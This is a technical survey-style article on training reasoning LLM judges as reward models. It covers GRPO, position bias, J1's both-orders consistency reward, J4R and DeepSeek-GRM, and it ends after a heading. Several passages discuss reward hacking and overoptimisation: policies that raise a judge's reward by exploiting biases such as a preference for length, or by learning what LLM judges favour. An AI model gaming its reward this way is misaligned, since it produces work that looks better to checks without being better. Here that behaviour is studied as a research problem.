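# Reward models that reason: training judges on verifiable verdicts, and the risk of rewarding consistency instead of correctness

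## How a judge is trained on verdicts that can be checked

A reasoning reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a verdict, which may be a score for an answer or a choice between two answers. Developers use its verdicts as the reward when training another language model, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. The technique combines two older ones. Reward models that learn from human preferences output only a number, and they have guided the training of chatbots since before ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Since 2025, several groups have applied this kind of training to the judge, using judging tasks whose correct verdict they know in advance.

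### Rewards where no exact checker exists

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, or a function that must pass unit tests, a short program can compute the reward. No program can do this for a short story or a piece of advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the success of training on checkable rewards does not carry over easily to such tasks, where developers still depend on a learned model to supply the reward.

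The usual learned model is a scalar reward model. It starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The user gave no number, so the reward model has to infer one. It does so with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that

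P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. To build such a model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

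A scalar reward model gives a score without the reasons for it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores one such model gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which presented the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the true sentence had barely more than a 50% chance of beating the short false one, and the longer false sentence had about a 54% chance of beating the true one. A reader can't tell from these scores whether the model missed the physics error or merely favoured length.

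A generative judge writes a rationale before its verdict. It can set out criteria, solve the problem and compare both answers with its own solution, and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports all of these habits in the judges it trained. A generative judge can also use more computation on a hard case, by reasoning for longer or by producing several judgments, whereas an ordinary scalar model computes one number and stops. Generative judges are slower, though, because they may have to write several hundred words for every answer they grade.

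A pairwise judge is given two answers and names the better one, while a pointwise judge is given one answer and scores it. A pairwise judge can compare the answers directly, and Whitehouse and colleagues found that their pairwise judge put a wider gap between good and bad answers than their pointwise judge did. Pointwise judges also sometimes give both answers the same score, which doesn't show which is better. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring them separately takes eight.

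### Making an answer key for judgment

Researchers can train a judge on questions that don't seem to have a checkable answer, such as which of two essays is better, by building pairs in which they already know the better answer. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label identifying the better one. The judge sees the prompt and the answers but not the label, writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict. A simple rule then assigns a verifiable judgment reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, so the reward itself involves no opinion. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way to train judges.

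Pointwise judges, which score each answer separately, can learn from the same pairs. The judge receives the reward if it gives the better answer the higher score. Where a reference score exists, the reward can also depend on how close the judge's score is to it. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used whole-number scores from 0 to 9 and set the reward at 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, with −1 for unusable output. An error of one point lowers the reward by about 0.01, and an error of three points lowers it by about 0.11.

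"Verifiable" is slightly too strong a word here, because the rule only checks that the verdict matches the label, and the label may be wrong. How likely the label is to be wrong depends on where it came from.

Human preference is the oldest source of labels. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, assembled 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Votes record what people like, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between annotators limits any model to 60 to 70% accuracy on some older preference test sets. Votes are even less reliable on hard questions, because a voter who cannot follow a proof may choose the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. This is the main objection to crowdsourced labels in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues,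 2024).

Mathematics and code allow firmer verdicts. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each hard question from one model, checked them automatically, and kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge cannot easily tell them apart by style. The automatic check marked some correct solutions wrong over trivial formatting, so a judge could have learned to look for bad formatting and would have lost reward for recognising correct mathematics. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the solutions and dropped every case in which it disagreed with the automatic check. A check can also pass a poor solution that reaches the right result by luck. Frick and colleagues discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% of the sampled answers were correct, partly to keep out multiple-choice guesses with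 nonsensical reasoning.

When neither votes nor checks are available, researchers can deliberately produce a worse answer. For its chat questions, the RM-Bench team prompted a model to insert factual errors into good answers and had human annotators confirm them. Part of J1's training data pairs a good answer with a reply to an altered version of the user's instruction. Such pairs are easy to make, but Frick and colleagues object that manufactured errors introduce a bias about what errors look like, and a judge that learns to spot them may miss the errors that models make unprompted. A reply to an altered instruction may also fit the original instruction quite well, which makes the label nearly arbitrary.

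If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a receives an average reward of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With one label in ten wrong, a perfect judge receives 0.90 and a judge with 80% accuracy receives 0.74, so training still favours the more accurate judge. Systematic errors are more serious. If the people who supplied the labels tended to favour long answers, a judge that learns to do the same can receive more reward than one that learns to recognise correct answers, and the training reward will rise in both cases.

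### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of these judges learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Each output then receives an advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the update:

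advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

During training, the judge is the policy. Suppose it reads one pair of answers and writes eight judgments, six of which name the better answer. Each correct judgment gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct judgment an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the correct judgments more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

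As the judge improves, the advantages change. When seven of the eight judgments are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65, so a rare mistake counts heavily. When all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the pair provides no training signal. The same happens when all eight are wrong, even though the judge most needs help on those pairs. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong output. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

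The advantage applies to the whole output, so every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same credit. J1's pairwise judgments settled at around 500 tokens. If the verdict is correct, all 500 get the same +0.58, however good or bad the reasoning was. A judge that solved the problem and found the error in answer A gets the same credit as one that picked answer B because it sounded more confident.

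This is a smaller problem in mathematics, where a guessed numerical answer is nearly always wrong. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Over many pairs, training should still discourage bad reasons, since a judge that trusts confident answers loses reward when those answers are wrong. But this works only if the training data contain enough pairs in which the bad reason leads to the wrong verdict.

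Hong and colleagues separate the choice of criteria from the rigour with which a judge applies them, and point out that a reward for the verdict alone gives no separate credit for either. They instead used the short explanations that annotators had attached to their preferences. A copy of the judge that could see the explanation served as a teacher, and the judge learned from it at each token. The resulting judges beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories, but the verdict-only judges remained competitive on objective categories such as mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing credit matters most where the choice of criterion decides the case. *DeepSeekMath* describes another option, a reward at the end of each reasoning step, but another model then has to grade the steps, and nobody has checked that model's verdicts.

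### Order, sample and rationale consistency

Many training methods reward consistency as well as correctness, or in place of it. Researchers use the word for three different comparisons.

Order consistency measures whether a judge gives the same verdict on a pair of answers after they swap places. It tests for position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes last. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs and found that the two verdicts differed on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A judge that chose at random each time would give different verdicts on about half the pairs, so the Llama figure suggests a strong bias towards one position. Newer models vary just as widely. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares judges on a collection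 of text summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second position in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. *DIAL* (2026) divides existing remedies into those that correct individual verdicts at the time of judging and those that change the judge through training. Pointwise judging avoids the usual form of position bias because the prompt contains only one answer, but it has a related bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that six judges, tested on four datasets, favoured certain positions in the list of score descriptions they chose from.

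Sample consistency compares a judge's verdicts across repeated runs on the same input. Language models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so eight runs on one pair can give six votes for A and two for B. Some researchers also compare verdicts from different points in training. A developer without labels can use the majority verdict as a substitute, called a pseudo-label.

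Rationale consistency compares the judge's reasons with a reference set of reasons, which might come from human annotators. It is the only one of these comparisons that uses information beyond the judge's own verdicts, and it is only as reliable as the reference.

None of this shows that a verdict is correct. If a deterministic judge, which always gives the same output for the same input, is right about every pair in both orders, it must name the same answer in both orders. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a rule that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent across orders and samples, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is the correct one.

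Whitehouse and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter J1 judge on pairs with one objectively correct answer, presenting each pair in both orders. The judge chose the correct answer both times on 61.2% of pairs, changed its verdict with the order on 21.9%, and chose the wrong answer both times on about 17%. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were correct about 78% of the time, compared with about 73% for verdicts from a single order. But comparing the two orders could not have exposed the errors in the other 22% or so of stable verdicts.

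One version of J1's reward is given only when the judge's verdicts are correct in both orders of the answers, so it still depends on the label. If the reward required only that the two verdicts agree, a judge that always picks the longer answer could earn it every time, whether or not that answer is better.

### Benchmarks and overoptimisation

Most of the numbers in this field come from a few benchmarks. RewardBench (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score in chat, safety and reasoning, so guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a harder set on which models score about 20 points lower on average. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and is not swayed by attractive formatting. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6%, which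 is below chance. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders and is marked wrong if it contradicts itself, so guessing separately each time would score 25%. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has one part based on human votes and another based on checkable correctness.

Arena-Hard is a different kind of test because it grades policies. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 difficult user prompts and used a model as the judge to compare each new answer with a baseline answer, presenting each pair in both orders. Any weakness in the judge therefore affects the benchmark's results.

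High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee that a judge will train a good policy. Frick and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation with later performance for their newer benchmark, so the mismatch may be partly due to flaws in RewardBench. But any benchmark presents a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever the judge overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure doesn't improve or gets worse.

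The classic measurement of overoptimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised policies against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They call this decline overoptimisation and connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

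They also found a regular shape in the curves. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. When the policy simply draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the bracket. More training data for the proxy gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but did not overoptimise noticeably more.

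The gold model in this experiment was itself a language model, so the curves measure departure from its preferences, and only by analogy from human preferences. The proxies were scalar models, which gave no reasons for their scores. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale have since used the same design with judges that reason.

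## J1: rewarding a verdict that is correct in both answer orders

J1 is a family of reasoning judges that Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta built in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained the judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters from Llama models, and the one with 32 billion from Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that could already reason at length. One of J1's reward rules gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders in which the two answers can be shown. The team calls this a consistency reward, which is slightly misleading because matching verdicts earn nothing if they are wrong.

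### Training on synthetic pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues used about 22,000 synthetic training pairs, while two of the scalar reward models in their comparison were trained on 237,000 and one million. In one of the synthetic pairs, the user asks whether three objects can stand in a line if the table is to the right of the bag and to the left of the box, while the bag is to the right of the box. The correct answer is no, and the good response gives the reasoning. To make the bad response, a language model rewrote the puzzle so that the arrangement became possible, then solved the new version. That response is fluent and correct for the altered puzzle but wrong for the user's. A judge can identify it by checking the logic or, without solving anything, by noticing that it restates conditions the user never gave.

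Each pair of answers enters a training batch twice, once in each order. The judge writes five judgments for each ordering, and GRPO compares their rewards. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, but even the trained judges changed many verdicts when the answers were swapped.

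The judge's output format made little difference. The 8B judge scored 59.8% on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) overall when it gave only a verdict, 60.2% when it gave each answer a score instead, and 59.5% when it gave both. An extra reward for varied output made the judge write at greater length and repeat itself, and its results got worse.

The team also tried two common additions to the reward: a penalty for a wrong verdict and a bonus for putting the reasoning and verdict in the required format. Neither raised the average score over five benchmarks, which was 61.8% with the plain rule, 60.4% with the penalty and 61.0% with the format bonus.

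The penalty couldn't help much because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group of eight judgments, six of them correct. If a wrong verdict earns −1 instead of 0, the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the standard deviation doubles from 0.433 to 0.866. A correct judgment still has an advantage of +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. As long as every output is either right or wrong, the two rules train the judge in the same way. If J1 used the standard formula, the difference between those two runs roughly shows how much benchmark scores vary by chance. The overall PPE score differed by 0.2 points and the JudgeBench score by 2.9.

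### Three rewards for the same two verdicts

When a judge sees a pair in both orders, it can be right both times, wrong both times, or change its verdict. If it changes its verdict, exactly one of the two is right. Let c be the share of pairs on which the judge is right both times and f the share on which it flips. Its average accuracy in a single order is then c + f/2, which can be rearranged as

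c = average accuracy − f/2.

Over many pairs, J1's consistency reward averages c, so it rewards accuracy and deducts half the flip rate. A judge can increase the reward by giving more correct verdicts, or by flipping less often at the same accuracy. A one-point drop in accuracy lowers the reward as much as a two-point rise in the flip rate.

An invented example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Judge A reasons about each of 100 pairs of answers, but its verdict sometimes changes when their order is swapped. Judge B always prefers the longer answer, which is the better one in 55 of the pairs.

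| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right in both orders | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong in both orders | 25 | 45 |
| Verdict flips | 35 | 0 |
| Reward for each correct verdict, averaged over the two orders | 57.5 | 55 |
| Reward only if both verdicts are correct | 40 | 55 |
| Reward if the two verdicts agree | 65 | 100 |

Rewarding each correct verdict favours judge A by a small margin. Although B is less accurate in either order, requiring the verdicts in both orders to be correct favours B, because A loses all credit for the 35 pairs where its verdict changes with the order. Rewarding agreement alone gives B the maximum reward, and would do the same for a judge that always preferred the shorter answer. ConsistRM, a later system, uses agreement instead of labels.

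So the both-correct reward can favour a less accurate judge over a more accurate one. But it rewards a stable verdict only when the verdict matches the label. Judge B earns nothing on the 45 pairs it gets wrong, and a judge must be right about every pair to earn the full reward. The example shows that a rise in the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders doesn't establish that the judge has become better at recognising good answers. It doesn't show that J1 learned a length rule or any other fixed rule.

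Which judge is more useful depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. With one verdict per pair, A is right more often. If the developer asks for both orders and discards the pairs on which the verdicts disagree, 65 of A's pairs remain and A is right on 40 of them (62%), while all 100 of B's remain and B is right on 55%. B is also more dangerous for training a policy, because its mistakes all favor longer answers and a policy can collect reward by writing at greater length. Verdicts that change with the order do less harm if the developer averages them, because they cancel and the pair gives no signal.

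### Why order deserves a place in the reward

Position bias is a large source of error. Before training, the 8B Llama model changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs in PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with checkable answers, when the order of the answers was swapped. If such a model supplies the reward for a policy and is given each pair in only one order, the reward will often depend on which answer came first.

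Judges trained to reason can still be sensitive to the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, another judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict, on the instruction-following part of PPE. Changing the answer order changed its accuracy by 46.2 points. The same change made a difference of 11.9 points for a 7B version of RM-R1, a similar judge, on another instruction-following test. A benchmark that shows each pair only once can therefore give either judge a good or a poor score, depending on how its makers arranged the answers.

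J1's rule also adds little computation, because the training batch already contains both orders and checking the two verdicts requires no further judgments. If the training worked perfectly, developers could also save computation later, because they would need to judge each pair in only one order.

J1's both-correct rule makes the condition for earning a reward stricter by requiring a correct verdict in both answer orders. The rule has no separate bonus for agreement, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes J1 as rewarding consistency on top of correctness.

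### What the stricter reward changed

J1 tests the rule on its 8B judge by comparing four models: the original Llama and three judges, one trained on each pair in one random order, one trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, and one trained on both orders with the both-correct reward. The paper reports the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders and the percentage of flips. Subtracting both figures from 100 gives roughly the percentage of pairs that the judge got wrong both times.

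| 8B model | PPE Correctness: right twice | PPE Correctness: flips | PPE Correctness: remainder (calculated) | JudgeBench: right twice | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: remainder (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.3% |
| One random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 30.5% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
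| Both orders, both-correct reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% |

On PPE Correctness, showing the judge both orders did not by itself reduce flips. The flip rate was 36.7% with one order and 36.8% with two. The both-correct reward cut it to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1 to 43.9%. But accuracy in a single order did not improve, going from 59.2 to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4 to 58.2% in the other. Subtracting the flipped and twice-correct pairs from the total leaves a remainder that rose from about 24.1 to 27.4%.

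Flips fell by 8.1 points, while pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points and pairs in neither group rose by 3.3. These are net changes, since the table doesn't follow individual pairs. If the judge had settled its flips by tossing a coin once per pair and keeping the result in both orders, the two increases would have been about equal. The actual split of about 59 to 41 is only slightly better.

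A second calculation, from the published accuracies, gives a slightly worse result. The share of pairs with no correct verdict in either order equals 100% minus the two single-order accuracies, plus the share judged correctly in both orders. On PPE Correctness, this share is 21.5% under the ordinary reward and 27.3% under the both-correct reward. The two calculations would agree if every output had contained a usable verdict, so perhaps some outputs contained none and the team did not count those pairs as flips. Either way, the stricter reward left more pairs that the judge got right in neither order.

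On JudgeBench, it is uncertain whether the remainder rose or fell. It fell from about 30.3 to 28.6% by the first calculation, but rose from 27.5 to 28.5% by the second. The benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the fall amounts to six of them. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0 to 45.4%, which is better evidence for the method, though that rise is also only 12 pairs.

The accuracies in each order also cast doubt on how much of its position bias the judge lost in this test. Under the ordinary reward, it scored 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. Under the both-correct reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6% in the same two orders. The gap stayed at about 12 points but changed direction, which suggests that the judge switched from favouring one position to favouring the other. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* separates position consistency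 (how often a verdict survives the swap) from preference fairness (how one-sided the favouritism is). In this test, consistency improved slightly and fairness hardly changed.

Errors might persist under the stricter reward because GRPO learns nothing from a group of judgments that all receive zero reward. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of finding the right answer to a hard pair in either order. Under the ordinary reward, a group of five judgments contains at least one correct one about 41% of the time. If the stricter rule matches each judgment in one order with a judgment in the other, both are correct only 1% of the time, and a group of five matches contains a success about 5% of the time. The stricter rule would therefore shift training from pairs the judge mostly gets wrong to pairs it already gets right fairly often. The published results fit this explanation but do not test it.

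A total position bias is even harder to correct. If the judge always picks the first answer, all five judgments are right in one order and all five are wrong in the other. Every reward within a group is then the same, so neither the ordinary reward nor the both-correct reward gives any signal. Both rules can correct the bias only if the judge occasionally picks the second answer.

### Comparing the two orders in one group

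*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the groups instead of the reward. It samples 32 judgments of a pair, 16 in each order, and rewards each correct verdict separately. It then adds together two advantages, one comparing a judgment with all 32 and the other comparing it only with the 16 in the same order. If a judge always picks the first answer, the comparison within each order is still useless because all 16 judgments get the same reward. The comparison across both orders gives the 16 correct judgments an advantage of +1 and the 16 wrong ones −1, so training discourages the judge from picking the first answer in the order where it is wrong.

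Xu and colleagues trained a 7B judge on about 10,000 pairs from mathematics and logical reasoning, and compared their method with ordinary GRPO on the same pairs in both orders. They report how often the judge was right in both orders and how often its two verdicts agreed. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the share of pairs it judged wrongly in both orders.

Ordinary GRPO raised agreement between the two answer orders on JudgeBench from 68.9 to 77.7%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose only from 49.1 to 51.7%, while the calculated share judged wrongly in both rose from 19.7 to 26.0%. Average accuracy in a single order, also calculated, fell from 64.7 to 62.9%. The reward depended only on correct verdicts, so J1's stricter rule is evidently not the only way to turn flips into stable mistakes.

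The combined groups did better. The judge was correct in both orders on 56.9% of JudgeBench pairs, and its single-order accuracy rose to about 66.3%. But it was still wrong in both orders on 24.3% of pairs, well above the initial 19.7%. On a new set of 1,483 reasoning problems, the share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, and the share it judged wrongly in both rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. Dropping the comparison within each order removed almost all of the benefit, so linking the orders isn't enough by itself.

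Xu and colleagues interpret flips as a sign that a judge is guessing. That fits their finding that judges flip more on harder tasks, though a judge that strongly prefers the first answer also flips, without guessing. On their reading, a judge that flips on a pair didn't understand it, and a reward can stop the flipping without improving the judge's understanding. In both experiments, some flips became correct verdicts and others became stable errors, which swapping the answer order no longer exposes.

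*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) later measured position bias in a related task, sorting items into ordered grades. Accuracy and consistency again varied separately, responding to different choices of model, prompt and procedure. None of the corrections it tested eliminated the bias.

### Scoring one answer at a time

J1 also trains pointwise judges with the same labels. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt, with one decimal place allowed, and earns the reward if it gives the better answer the higher score. J1 calls this distant supervision because the labels identify the better answer but don't specify what score either should get. Pointwise judgments are shorter, typically 300 to 400 tokens, because the judge has no second answer to compare.

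Swapping the answers cannot change these scores, but the judge may give both answers the same score. The J1 paper puts such ties in the same column as the flips of pairwise judges, since neither yields a reliable choice. But a tie is visible as soon as both answers are scored, and it gives neither answer an advantage in training. Detecting a flip requires running the judge in both orders. With only one order, half of the flipped pairs look like confident verdicts for the wrong answer.

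Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge at 32B, along with a third that they trained on both tasks and could use for either. The values in the last column are again calculated.

| 32B judge on PPE Correctness | Right in both orders, or higher score for the right answer | Flips or ties | Remainder (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairwise | 65.2% | 14.5% | 20.3% |
| Pointwise | 69.3% | 13.0% | 17.7% |
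| Trained on both, judging pairs | 67.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained on both, scoring singly | 70.6% | 10.5% | 18.9% |

By this strict standard, the pointwise judge beats the pairwise one. The J1 team notes that the ranking reverses if each pair appears in only one random order, because the pairwise judge is then right about 74% of the time. But that comparison counts every tie as a failure. If a coin toss settled the ties, the pointwise judge would be right on 75.8% of pairs and still be ahead. Much of the apparent trade-off between the two methods therefore comes from how ties are counted.

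Training on both tasks raised pairwise accuracy in a single order from 74.6 to 76.8%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 65.2 to 67.0%. The flip rate also rose, from 14.5 to 17.0%, while the calculated remainder fell from 20.3 to 16.0%. The judge became more accurate but less consistent, the reverse of what happened to the 8B judge on PPE Correctness. A reward for agreement alone would therefore have favoured the less accurate judge, which was not trained on both tasks.

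Ties are also fairly easy to reduce by averaging many scores for each answer. J1's scores bunch between 8 and 10, so two answers often get the same score, but their averages seldom match. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 70B pointwise judge from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts raised the pairwise judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%. DeepSeek-GRM's method centres on this kind of repeated sampling.

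Pointwise judges are immune to the order of the answers, but they can be affected by the order of the score descriptions when the prompt lists one for each possible score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that rearranging this list changed which answer scored highest in 21 to 38% of cases, even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested. J1's prompt gives a range from 0 to 10 without such a list, so the result may not apply to it directly, but adding a detailed scoring guide could bring the problem back.

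### From benchmark to training reward

On PPE Correctness, training raised the 70B Llama model's score from 65.7% to 72.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 66.5% to 74.6%. Training Qwen3-32B on both tasks raised its score to 76.8%. This version improved on all five subjects in the benchmark, with gains ranging from 7.5 points in instruction following to 15 points on graduate-level science questions. It also outscored DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, two widely used reasoning models of 2025, on three of five benchmarks.

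The gain from training depends heavily on the starting model. On JudgeBench, training raised the 70B Llama from 48.6 to 60.0%, but Qwen3-32B only from 70.8 to 71.4%, a difference of about two pairs. Qwen3 had already learned to reason on checkable problems, the kind JudgeBench uses, so it may have had less left to learn. Qwen3-32B still gained 7.1 points on a test of instruction following.

To find out how much the reasoning itself contributes, the team trained an ordinary scalar reward model from the same 8B Llama on the same pairs. J1 scored 59.8% on PPE as a whole, compared with 57.5% for the scalar model, and also scored higher on three of the other four benchmarks. The comparison is fair, but J1's advantage is modest and it is much slower.

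The effect of the both-correct reward on the larger judges is unknown, because J1 reports that ablation only for the 8B model. Even for that model, it's unclear whether the best-known results depend on the reward. The 8B judge's main result on PPE Correctness, 59.2%, matches that of the judge trained on both orders with the ordinary reward. A developer may therefore be able to match J1's accuracy without the stricter reward, which should improve consistency more than accuracy.

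None of these tests involves a policy that adapts to the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a larger project that included several members of the J1 team, used a 32B J1 judge as the reward model for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller policy. The judge compared and scored several of the policy's answers at once, and the policy trained on those scores. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with a strong scalar reward model or a rule-based answer checker. The advantage was largest when the training problems had answers that are hard for a simple program to verify, such as matrices or piecewise functions.

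For mathematics, this is good evidence that the reward tracked correctness, because the five benchmarks are scored against known answers rather than J1's verdicts. The evidence from open-ended instructions is weaker because the project used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another language model picks the winner. A policy could improve its score on these benchmarks by learning what language-model judges reward.

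The project also found two conditions for success. First, the judge had to be clearly stronger than the policy. This was easy with a 32-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, but would be harder for a developer training a frontier model. Second, the judge had to learn from answers written by the policy itself, with labels from a stronger model or a verifier. Judges trained on other models' answers gave weaker signals, and so did GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the team prompted to judge without training it for the task. J1's original 22,000 pairs came from other models, so a developer who wants to use such a judge as a reward has to collect new pairs from the policy and find a trustworthy source of labels.

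## DeepSeek-GRM: sampling many judgments and combining them

DeepSeek-GRM is a family of reasoning judges from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025, revised September 2025) describes an attempt to build a judge that becomes more accurate as it spends more computation on each case. The main model is built on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. It writes its own criteria for each query and scores the answers against them. A developer can run it many times on the same answers and add up the scores.

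### Writing the criteria before applying them

The prompt gives the judge four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge adds criteria that suit the query, which the paper calls principles, and gives each a weight. It then critiques the answers and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For a user who wanted a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors, the judge assigned 30% to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, which agreed with the label. A scalar reward model trained on the same preference data scored the other answer higher. The weights only guide the judge, which writes the final scores itself instead of having a program calculate them.

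The paper calls this pointwise judging because each answer gets its own score. But unlike J1's pointwise judge, this judge normally reads all the answers in one prompt, so their order can affect the scores. To reduce this bias, the team shuffles the answers before sampling each judgment.

Self-written principles did little for models without special training. They raised Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 59.1 to 64.0%, but slightly lowered it on an instruction-following test, and they didn't help GPT-4o on either test. Both models improved on both tests when the team kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. But the team used the test questions' labels to select those principles, so they may have contained hints about the answers. The trained judge provides better evidence that principles help, because its average accuracy over four benchmarks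 fell from 69.9 to 67.5% without them.

### Filtered fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

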